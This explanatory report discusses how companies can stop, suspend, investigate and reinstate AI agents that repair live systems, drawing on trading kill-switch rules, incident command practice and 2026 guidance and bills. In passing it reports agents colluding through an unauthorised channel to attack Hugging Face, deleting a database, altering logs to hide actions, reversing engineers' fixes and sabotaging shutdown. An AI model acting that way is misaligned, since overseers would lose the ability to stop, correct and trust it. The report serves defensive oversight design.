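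The regulation requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, either to have direct access to the switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who has it. It doesn't name one post to control the switch. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor the algorithm in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. People who didn't build the algorithm and don't profit from it can therefore get it stopped.

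ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets supervisor, says that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them, though a firm with several trading systems doesn't need a single button for all of them. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the documentation for a trading platform, describes cancelling subsets of orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm.

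The regulation also makes restarting harder than stopping. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Because an abrupt halt can do harm, firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and must have another way to manage their outstanding orders and positions.

A kill switch of this kind cancels only unfilled orders, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Similarly, stopping the shop's agent would not reverse refunds it had already paid, so a stop needs to be early as well as complete. The published material does not compare trading losses before and after the rule, so the argument for the rule rests mostly on reasoning from cases like Knight's.

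### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies will rent a repair agent instead of building one. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut down a rented agent. Bills in the US Congress would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them, but wouldn't settle who can stop an agent running at a customer's company.

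The trading rules require everyone who can cut the connection to be able to stop orders. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. A broker that lets clients trade under its own identity must be able to stop their orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request if a technical fault prevents the member from doing so.

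The shop should be able to block the vendor's agent in its own systems without calling the vendor, by revoking the identity the agent uses there. The vendor should be able to stop the agent on its own servers, which may be the only way to end work the shop can't see. The agent should run in the shop's systems only while both parties allow it. If the vendor stops the agent because of a fault, the shop shouldn't be able to restart it alone, and the vendor shouldn't be able to restore access that the shop has withdrawn.

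A vendor that finds a fault at one customer might suspend the agent for all its customers, and the shop could lose its repair agent in the middle of an outage. The contract should require the vendor to give immediate notice of any suspension, and the SREs should be able to do the agent's essential work by hand.

### Proving that the agent has lost access

A "suspended" status on a dashboard shows only that someone gave the order. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, which test whether an agent told to stop can still reach any system and whether it is still doing anything. An agent would have to pass before getting any access. The article also calls for testing agents as a team, citing the July attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to work separately, communicated through an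 unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The shop could run such a drill in a rehearsal copy of its systems:

1. The agent and several sub-agents start a harmless task, with some jobs still in the queue.
2. Someone outside the agent's team suspends the agent, using the normal control.
3. For longer than any token should last, testers present the agent's old credentials to each system and record whether the system refuses them.
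4. Testers check for new actions from the queue, the sub-agents or a restarted process.

The most useful result is the time between the order to stop and the last request that any system accepted. If that time is four minutes, an agent with the same delay in production could break another 460 checkouts after the order to stop. The credentials test is fairly robust because it depends on the systems that receive the requests, not on how the agent behaves during the test.

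A rehearsal copy can still differ from production, which may contain an old token that nobody listed. The shop should repeat the credential test on the live systems at a quiet time, using harmless requests. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly asks companies when they last replaced all their credentials "for real rather than on paper". EU trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year, and periodically test whether they can reach staff with enough authority in an emergency, including outside trading hours. An annual drill seems too rare for an agent whose tools change every month, so the shop should also run one after any change to the agent's access or sub-agents.

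### Giving the agent its powers back

Suppose the SRE suspended the remediation agent at 3:20 a.m. and engineers restored checkout by hand. The service owner would like the agent back before the sale starts at six. Reinstatement, the decision to let a suspended agent act again, should wait until someone has found the cause, changed the agent's limits where necessary and reviewed the evidence.

The search for a cause should cover more than the last mistake. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk went on using data from a weekend test. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but never asked whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did. If the shop's agent misread a log from the new checkout version, the engineers should correct its instructions for that log and also ask which other logs it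 might misread.

Sometimes they won't find a cause, because an agent may not repeat its mistake when they try to reproduce it. A run of successes is a poor substitute for finding the cause, since even after 20 clean trials in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be 14%. If the cause remains unknown, the agent should return only with narrower access or a lower autonomy level, so that another failure would do less damage.

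The review must also cover what the agent left behind. Before a restart, Gulf News recommends checking unfinished transactions, correcting records and finding any scheduled work that is still active. Otherwise the agent might resume a half-finished repair on a system that engineers have since changed. Reviewers should also check whether anything continued after the suspension, because that would mean the suspension partly failed, which is a separate fault.

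As with promotions, the agent owner should present the case for reinstatement, the service owner should decide, and the SREs should be able to refuse. The security team must also agree if there is any sign that an attacker influenced the agent. Software can support this division, as in GDP Labs' system, where the ordinary gateway can suspend an agent but reactivating it takes a higher level of access. At the shop, the agent might return at L1, where it only suggests repairs, and regain its other rights one kind of action at a time.

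This process would be excessive after a false alarm, and it could make people reluctant to stop an agent. The shop could let the SRE on call and one other person, both from outside the agent's team, restore the agent within an hour if they agree that it did nothing wrong. Nobody should be penalized for stopping an agent in good faith. Longer suspensions need a review date, or the agent may stay off because nobody is responsible for deciding whether to restart it.

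### Are kill switches the wrong remedy?

*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and services, and that shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the incident. It also says that no emergency shutdown would have prevented this year's best-known cases, which it attributes to poor configuration and monitoring. It says organisations should instead be able to revoke one agent's credentials without affecting anything else, and should map what each system depends on.

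The article's objection to shutting everything down is a good one, and it explains why a Red Button should be used only in an extreme emergency. But the objection doesn't apply to revoking one agent's credentials, which is also a form of suspension. A company that can choose how much to stop doesn't have to rely on a single switch for everything.

A stop limits how long a mistake continues but doesn't prevent the first one. It would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars, but it probably wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent reportedly deleted the database in nine seconds.

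For companies with many agents, the article's most important point is probably about visibility, since nobody can revoke a token they don't know about. IT Brew quotes Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, who advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups, each with its own identity and limits. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent stops unless someone renews its access. This protects the shop even when nobody has noticed a problem. But if the credential expires halfway through a rollback, two versions of checkout are left running, just as they would be after a badly timed press of the Red Button. The agent should therefore confirm that it has enough time to finish a rollback before starting one.

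## Who is in charge when an agent is part of an incident?

Normally, several people share authority over the shop's remediation agent, and some of them can veto the others. An outage leaves little time for that, so many companies put an incident commander in charge until the outage is over. Firefighters devised this system in 1968, according to Google's *Incident Response*.

As Google describes its process, whoever declares an incident normally becomes its commander and also acts as operations lead and communications lead until they give those roles to someone else. The outgoing commander hands over command explicitly, saying "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and staying on the call until the other person has clearly accepted.

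The engineer who already understands the fault usually shouldn't command the response. *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), by the incident-management consultancy Great Circle, points out that whoever took over that engineer's technical work would have to start almost from scratch. The commander also has to organize the responders. During one outage, Google's customers in Europe couldn't create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The first commander didn't assign roles, so responders pursued separate investigations until a more experienced colleague set up a formal structure two hours in. Google doesn't estimate how much of the outage this caused.

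Malcolm broke the rule that only the operations team may change the system during an incident. Without that rule, responders may undo each other's work or lose track of which change helped. An agent that makes repairs unasked also breaks the rule, and it can do so within seconds and repeatedly.

Google's checks on its own agents only partly prevent this. Actus confirms that a repair addresses an open incident, but during an incident only the operations team is supposed to make changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether the incident commander or operations lead must agree to an agent's repair.

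### Responder, suspected cause or bystander

How much authority should pass to the commander depends on the agent's part in the incident.

| The agent's part | What passes to the commander | What does not pass | When ordinary rights return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder, helping with the repair | Assigning its tasks and approving its actions, usually through the operations lead | Widening its access or raising its disruption limit | When the incident closes or the operations lead releases the agent |
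| Suspected cause | Suspending it and preventing changes to its configuration | Deciding to reinstate it | After a separate reinstatement decision |
| Bystander, working on something else | Pausing its changes to the affected systems | Control over its work elsewhere | When the commander lifts the pause |

Google's AI Operator lets engineers comment on each step of its investigation or redirect it. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident to a person and posts its full investigation history, so nobody has to start again. During an incident at the shop, the agent should wait for the operations lead's approval even for a restart it may normally do alone, because the lead may be about to do something incompatible. The lead could approve such restarts for the next 30 minutes to avoid delaying each one. If someone else takes over as operations lead, they should confirm any approval that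 the agent hasn't yet used.

When an agent may have caused an incident, its owner's role is to explain how it works. The owner shouldn't edit its instructions or clear its memory, even to fix an obvious mistake. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project on AI security, makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the order, and the legal team is consulted. Consulting lawyers first may suit a model that customers talk to, but the shop can suspend its repair agent and tell its lawyers afterwards.

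Agents outside the response are easy to overlook, and a commander can't pause an agent they don't know exists, so the shop needs a list of the agents that can change each service. When someone declares an incident, software could automatically make every agent outside the response read-only on checkout, the payments service and the stock database. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests read-only tools as an alternative to disabling an agent's tools completely.

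The pause should not apply to agents that must run continuously to keep a service running, and service owners should list these exceptions in advance. Before a paused agent resumes, it should check what the engineers have changed.

### May the commander widen an agent's access?

The commander should be able to suspend any agent, apart from the listed exceptions, but not widen any agent's access. Suspending an agent usually does little harm, and someone can reverse it later. Wider access may lead to damage that nobody can reverse, and access granted in an emergency can easily remain after the emergency ends. The commander's role also doesn't require deep technical knowledge, so a commander may not realise what a permission allows. An attacker could cause an outage in the hope that someone would give a manipulated agent more access.

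The commander can order an engineer to restart the stock database but can't let the agent do it, because the stock team has agreed to the engineer's access and not to the agent's. The commander can usually get the same repair by asking someone who already has permission. But if that person takes ten minutes to answer during a full outage, the shop loses about 2,300 checkouts.

The stock team could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance to a narrow emergency permission that the commander can activate and that expires when the incident ends. The database's owner would still have decided what the permission covers, even though the commander would choose when to use it.

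Some decisions are too large for the commander to make alone. According to Google's book on security and reliability, unless the danger is extreme, executives typically decide whether to shut down a critical system, and the commander advises them. At the shop, the commander could suspend the agent without approval but would normally need the chief executive's agreement to close checkout for the morning.

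### Restoring service or preserving evidence

According to Google, SREs usually repair a system first and investigate later, because nobody is trying to stop them from fixing an ordinary fault. Security teams normally finish investigating before they repair anything, because an attacker may be watching and, if they notice the response, may go quiet or destroy systems on the way out. Google therefore considers it a common mistake to change passwords too early or to take systems offline before the full extent of the attack is clear.

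A faulty agent fits neither pattern well. It can resist repair even without an attacker, for example by repeatedly reversing an engineer's change that it has classified as the fault. An SRE might restart the agent to clear the problem. But if someone planted instructions in a log file, the restart could erase the only record that the agent had read them.

Published advice differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containing the incident, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping ongoing harm first and wants containment to be reversible. If a bad traffic shift breaks 116 checkouts a minute and copying takes ten minutes, the shop loses nearly 1,160 checkouts before containment begins.

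Pausing the agent can avoid most of this conflict if the pause blocks its credentials and freezes its process without clearing its memory. Investigators can then make their copies while engineers repair checkout. The Coalition also lists resetting the agent's memory as a containment measure, but that should wait until the copies are made. Investigators need a record of which credentials the agent used, but the credentials themselves can stay blocked.

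The shop could decide which response leads as follows:

1. While an agent is causing harm, the commander pauses it, whatever the suspected cause. Nobody restarts it or clears its memory.
2. If there is no sign of an attacker or a data leak, an SRE commands and restoring checkout comes first. The agent stays paused until someone has copied the evidence.
3. If there is such a sign, a security engineer takes command. SREs can continue restoring checkout but need the commander's agreement before changing any system the attacker may have reached.
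4. If waiting could expose more customer data or cause other serious harm, the commander shuts off the affected system at once, even if that alerts the attacker.

This works because engineers can usually restore checkout without restarting the agent. If the checkout servers hold evidence, engineers can take one out of service and preserve it while they repair the rest. Signs of an attacker might include an instruction that nobody at the shop wrote, or data sent to an unfamiliar address. Under this rule, security will sometimes take charge when the agent has only misread a log. That would delay some repairs, but missing an attack could expose customers' card numbers.

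There should be only one commander in either case. NHI Management Group proposes dividing containment so that security handles evidence, platform engineers isolate the agent's software and AI engineers quarantine its prompts and memory. This makes sense if somebody decides the order. Otherwise, a platform engineer might delete the machine before anyone has copied the agent's memory.

Great Circle's *security incidents vs availability incidents* (2025) recommends using the same process for both kinds of incident, with some changes for duration and secrecy. Great Circle's consultant, who used to lead incident management at Slack, says Slack resolved about half of its outages in under two hours, but that security incidents often last days or weeks. The shop might therefore declare the outage over at 11 a.m. but keep the agent suspended for two weeks.

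An agent helping with a security response may be able to read the incident chat. If an attacker might be influencing the agent, the responders should move to a channel it can't reach. They should also define terms such as "mitigated". Google points out that a product team may consider an attack mitigated once the attacker's tools are gone, while a security team wants to know that the attacker can't return.

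### Reconstructing what the agent did

The Cloud Security Alliance notes that traditional incident response assumes the evidence is in places such as system logs and disk images. These sources might show that the remediation agent used a valid credential to move half of the checkout traffic, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to identify the records that investigators need after an attack on an agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and the trade publication SC Media offer similar lists. For the shop, the main records would be:

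| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read, including its instructions, logs and tool results | Whether it received an attacker's instruction |
| What it read from and wrote to its memory | Whether a mistake came from an earlier session |
| Each tool call, with its settings, result and time | What the agent changed, and in what order |
| The identity and permissions it used, and who delegated the task | On whose authority it acted |
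| The autonomy level in effect, and any approvals | Whether a person saw the plan first |
| Versions of the model, tools, instructions and policies | What had changed since the agent last worked correctly |
| Messages exchanged with other agents | Whether another agent started the chain of events |
| The state of each affected system before and after | What engineers may need to restore |

The Coalition for Secure AI explains that a model may produce a different output from the same input, so the organization has to keep the original output. Investigators can't rely on running the agent again to fill gaps in the record.

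Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. This casts doubt on the claim by Papapanagiotou and colleagues that displaying the reasoning and recording the agent's actions makes every autonomous decision "fully auditable". SC Media recommends recording what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. Investigators can use the written reasoning to decide where to look, but they should base their conclusions on the other records.

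The shop should store these records where the agent can't change them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs to hide what it did. They also mention inconsistent clocks. If two systems' clocks differ by a minute, the shop could blame the wrong agent for starting an outage.

A vendor may not keep its copies for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. The shop therefore needs its own copies, with restricted access because they may contain customer data.

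Responders also need some of this information during the incident. SC Media suggests testing whether a company can, within two minutes, trace any agent's credential to the person who authorised the work. During the bad traffic shift, about 230 checkouts would be lost even in that time.

### Twenty minutes at the shop

Suppose checkout becomes slow in the northern region one weekday morning, and the remediation agent proposes sending half the traffic to the south. The SRE on call approves, but neither the agent nor the SRE has checked whether the southern region can reach the payments service, and it can't. The shop hasn't yet built an automatic halt or reversal, and traffic is average.

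| Time | What happens | Who decides | Failed checkouts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The remediation agent shifts half of the traffic south | SRE on call | 0 |
| 10:02 | An alert reaches the SRE | Nobody yet | 230 |
| 10:03 | A capacity agent finds the northern servers half idle and removes half of them | The agent, under a standing permission from the platform team | 350 |
| 10:05 | The SRE wants to reverse the shift, but the agent owner wants the agent to try another repair | Unclear | 580 |
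| 10:09 | The SRE declares an incident and leads operations while a colleague takes command | SRE, then the commander | 1,040 |
| 10:10 | The remediation agent is paused | Commander | 1,160 |
| 10:11 | The SRE finds too few servers in the north and starts adding more | Operations lead | 1,270 |
| 10:14 | The new servers start, and the capacity agent removes them before any traffic arrives | The agent, still under its standing permission | 1,620 |
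| 10:17 | The SRE traces the removals, the capacity agent is paused, and the SRE adds the servers again | Commander and operations lead | 1,970 |
| 10:20 | Traffic returns north and the failures stop | Operations lead | 2,310 |
| 10:33 | The recovery checks pass and the incident closes | Service owner accepts the result, and the commander closes the incident | 2,310 |

Unclear authority accounts for ten of the twenty minutes. The SRE and the agent owner spend four of those ten arguing because neither is in command. Google's guidelines call for declaring an incident whenever customers can see the outage, so the SRE could have declared one at 10:05 without persuading anyone.

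The other six minutes are lost because nobody responding to the outage knows about the capacity agent. If declaring the incident had automatically paused bystander agents, the first set of new servers would have stayed up. With both changes, service would have returned at 10:10, and about 1,160 fewer checkouts would have failed.

When the incident closes, the commander lifts the pause on the capacity agent. It did what its owners had told it to do, but the platform team should reconsider whether to let it remove servers right after a traffic shift. The remediation agent stays suspended until the service owner and the others responsible for reinstatement have reviewed it.

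Real repairs can also move a problem elsewhere. During a Google Home outage, engineers redirected traffic away from a data centre where errors had risen. According to Google, the errors then appeared in other places because the underlying problem was a limit on requests.

### Who takes over from a suspended agent?

At 10:11, someone has to know how to add servers and move traffic by hand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, argue that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive as AI takes over routine repairs. They want SREs to spend their time setting limits for agents and checking the data used to evaluate them.

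This is reasonable for repetitive work, since SREs don't need to restart servers by hand to stay in practice. But Google's design still depends on people in the hardest cases, such as incidents that AI Operator can't explain or a catastrophe in which SREs press the Red Button. SREs would have little recent practice when those cases arise.

Google's earlier book on running services takes a different view of practice, saying that skill in managing incidents "atrophies quickly when it's not in constant use". This claim is based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement, and it concerns coordinating people more than making technical repairs. But it agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' argument that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it.

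The loss of practice could be large. Suppose the shop has six SREs and rolls back checkout twice a month. Without the agent, each SRE would do a rollback about once every three months. If the agent handles nine rollbacks in ten, each SRE would do one only every two and a half years.

Loss of skill would also make people more reluctant to stop an agent that may be faulty. The shop's threshold for stopping the agent in a full outage was a 25% chance of a fault, based on an engineer being able to repair checkout in 20 minutes. If the engineer is out of practice and needs 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 40%. The shop would then leave the agent running even if there were a one in three chance that it was faulty.

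Teams can practise incident response without much extra effort. Crume and colleagues recommend regular "Wheel of Misfortune" exercises, and Google describes exercises in which people role-play incidents that colleagues have already solved. Google also suggests using incident command for planned changes that involve several teams, so that people practise the roles outside emergencies. The shop already rehearses rollbacks, so its six SREs could take turns doing one by hand each week.

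Exercises may still miss what people have forgotten, because organisers tend to choose familiar faults. The shop could run without the remediation agent for one quiet working day each quarter, with someone ready to restore it. Repairs would probably be slower, but if the SREs couldn't keep checkout running, the shop would know it isn't yet ready to suspend the agent for the days or weeks a security investigation might take.

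## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws rarely mention agents that repair live systems, so a company has to work out which general rules apply to its agents. Most binding rules place duties on the organisation and let it choose which of its people hold the authority. Financial firms face the most binding rules, including British and EU requirements for impact tolerances and trading kill functions. Official advice is more specific about agents but isn't binding. The shutdown laws that politicians proposed in 2026 were still unfinished in late November.

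### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies most of its rules on human control only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Halting safely would be difficult for a repair agent, because a stop halfway through a rollback leaves two versions of checkout running.

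Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the shop's agent were high-risk, naming an SRE as overseer probably wouldn't satisfy this rule if only the agent owner could suspend the agent. But the deployer may organise its own staff, so the shop could give the job to the service owner, an SRE or someone else.

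The deployer must also suspend a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The shop's staff need a much broader right to suspend, because a traffic shift that broke 2,300 checkouts would cost the shop money but would not normally create that kind of danger.

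Most infrastructure agents probably aren't high-risk. The label covers AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The list also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which the Act's introductory text describes as components that protect people or the physical infrastructure but aren't necessary for the system to function. One of its examples is the fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. An agent that ran those alarms would probably count, but one that restarted servers in the same building probably wouldn't.

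An agent can still become high-risk because of another task. The list also covers AI that allocates work according to people's individual behaviour. If the shop let its agent choose which engineer to wake based on how each had performed in past incidents, the agent might fall under that rule.

The high-risk obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

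Separate rules apply to companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models. TechRadar's opinion article against kill switches points out that Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents, but does not mention a red button. However, Article 14 requires something very similar to a red button for high-risk systems.

### Technology risk in EU finance

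The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It covers their technology in general, so it applies to a bank's repair agent whether or not that agent is high-risk AI.

DORA gives ultimate responsibility for technology risk to the management body, usually the board. The board must approve the firm's strategy for keeping its systems running, decide how much technology risk to tolerate and set clear roles for the people who manage that risk. It can delegate the work but remains responsible, even if a vendor supplies the agent.

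The act also affects individual repairs, because firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. Rules issued under DORA require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. An agent acting alone both requests and carries out a repair, so a bank would presumably need an independent team to approve a class of repairs in advance. The bank still has to choose that team and decide which repairs are safe enough for a standing approval.

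Firms must also design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading. A bank can use this capability to isolate a faulty agent, but it still has to decide who may do so at night.

### Joint advice from five countries

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, which NCSC-NZ published as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The guidance creates no legal duties. The NSA, a US intelligence agency that helped write it, says only that organisations "are encouraged" to adopt its measures.

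The agencies are clearest about who should decide which actions need a person's approval. In the text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, they assign that decision to "system designers or operators" and say that nobody should delegate it to the agent. An agent therefore shouldn't decide for itself when to ask an SRE for approval. But when a company rents an agent, the designer and the operator are different organisations, and the agencies don't say whose choice should prevail. They also don't say who should decide within the operator's company.

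The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Taken literally, "system resets" could include restarting one of checkout's 40 instances, which the shop's agent is allowed to do without approval. But the agencies also tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the shop could reasonably treat that restart as minor. The people who classify the actions therefore have a large influence on how much the agent does without approval.

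The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. This would interrupt the SREs less often, but it would add less protection if all the agents used the same model.

Their advice on privilege is stricter. An agent should have only the access its task requires, receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and never change its own privileges. Software should check the agent's permissions at every request. In one of their scenarios, a company grants a procurement agent broad access and reviews it only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

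In a second scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. The agencies therefore want software to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The shop would want the same rule for its remediation agent.

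The agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and clearly assign responsibility for errors. This is sensible but incomplete, because a company could follow it by making the on-call site reliability engineer responsible for an agent whose access and autonomy somebody else controls. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's autonomy gradually, based on continuous evaluation, and reducing it after failures. They leave each organisation to decide who makes those judgements.

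The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This seems to rule out production repair, since a checkout rollback is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. Yet the agencies also describe how people should approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. One way to reconcile the two is to let agents do minor work alone and only propose the rest. Google's AI Operator, which works roughly this way, would then be broadly consistent with the advice.

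The agencies warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarting servers. At the shop, the service owner could be very pleased with such an agent for months because checkout would rarely go down, while the servers went without the updates the security team relies on. This supports giving the security team a say in the agent's goals as well as its access.

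### Five questions from the UK's NCSC

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, also published a shorter summary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it tells companies to settle five questions before they deploy an agent:

- Who owns it?
- Who approves its access?
- Who monitors its behaviour?
- Who reviews incidents?
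- Who can stop it?

This advice about decision rights is unusually direct, and a small company could answer the five questions in an afternoon. But the questions omit several decisions the shop has to make, including how much disruption to accept, who may widen the agent's autonomy, who judges that checkout has recovered and who may restart the agent. A company that answers only these questions might assume that anyone who can stop an agent can also restart it.

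The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The advice is for people who design and operate systems in organisations of every size, according to *cyber roundup new ai agent risks and how to address them* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

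According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice asks organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operations. For higher-risk activity, it also asks them to monitor the agent in real time and be able to intervene. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model, because an agent may bypass them.

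Organisations should also be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model. If the shop's security team controls the network, and the person named as responsible does not, the SRE on call needs a command that triggers the block without waking anyone on that team. The NCSC lets the organisation decide how to arrange this and who is responsible.

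This advice isn't binding, but after an accident a court or regulator might ask why a company had ignored published official advice. The company would have a poor answer if it had never decided who could stop the agent.

### Singapore and NIST

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it and define when a person must approve its actions. Each organisation is responsible for choosing the accountable people and the approval points, as under the joint guidance.

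The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how to identify AI agents and authorise their actions. NIST was asking for comments on a possible project, so the paper isn't a standard that companies can comply with yet. The work could eventually make it easier to show which agent acted and on whose behalf, but a company would still need to decide who may grant the authority attached to an agent's identity.

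A proposed US law would give NIST a larger role. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September. The Act would ask NIST to write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether their use is acceptable. Unlike most of the year's proposals, it addresses organisations that use agents. Its sponsors hadn't formally introduced it by mid-September.

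### The shutdown proposals of 2026

Several politicians proposed emergency shutdown powers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July, with a sponsor's revised outline in November |
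| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The developer | A senator blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Governor's office had drafted legislation by 26 November |

The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

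According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system. The developer would carry out the order, and the government could check that it had done so. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a developer to disable one capability or restrict some users' access. They could act if unintended AI behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They could also act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitoring.

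The bill may not cover the kind of incident that inspired it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and to systems that the company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That power would apply to developing AI, so it is even less relevant to a repair agent working in someone else's systems.

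Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave control of the kill switch with the companies that develop AI. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent and that Senator Rand Paul objected, which stopped that attempt but did not defeat the bill. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription analysis. His worry is reasonable if the requirement covers every product that contains AI, but it applies less to the House bill, whose thresholds exclude nearly all companies.

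California has moved further towards a state shutdown power. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's September executive order required a study of a kill switch but did not require companies to install anything. In 2024, he vetoed a bill that contained a shutdown requirement.

The resulting report recommends letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, says officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and withdraw the order once the immediate danger passed. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt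 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate, rather than just claim, that they could shut down their models.

The recommendations aren't law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants the legislature to pass them within 30 days of his late November announcement, before he leaves office.

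The UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar, the government said that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. *Cyber security* (2026), an update from the law firm Osborne Clarke, says that May's King's Speech carried the bill over to the next session of Parliament, so it had no final vote in the spring. The government's objection is serious for a national switch, but it doesn't apply to a company stopping an agent in its own systems, because that requires no control over models abroad.

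### What a developer's switch means for the shop

Most of these proposals concern developers because a powerful model can cause harm through many customers at once, and only its developer can stop it everywhere. The shop, as one of those customers, would have no duties under the House bill because it doesn't train models or sell access to them. But an order to the developer could still disable the shop's remediation agent.

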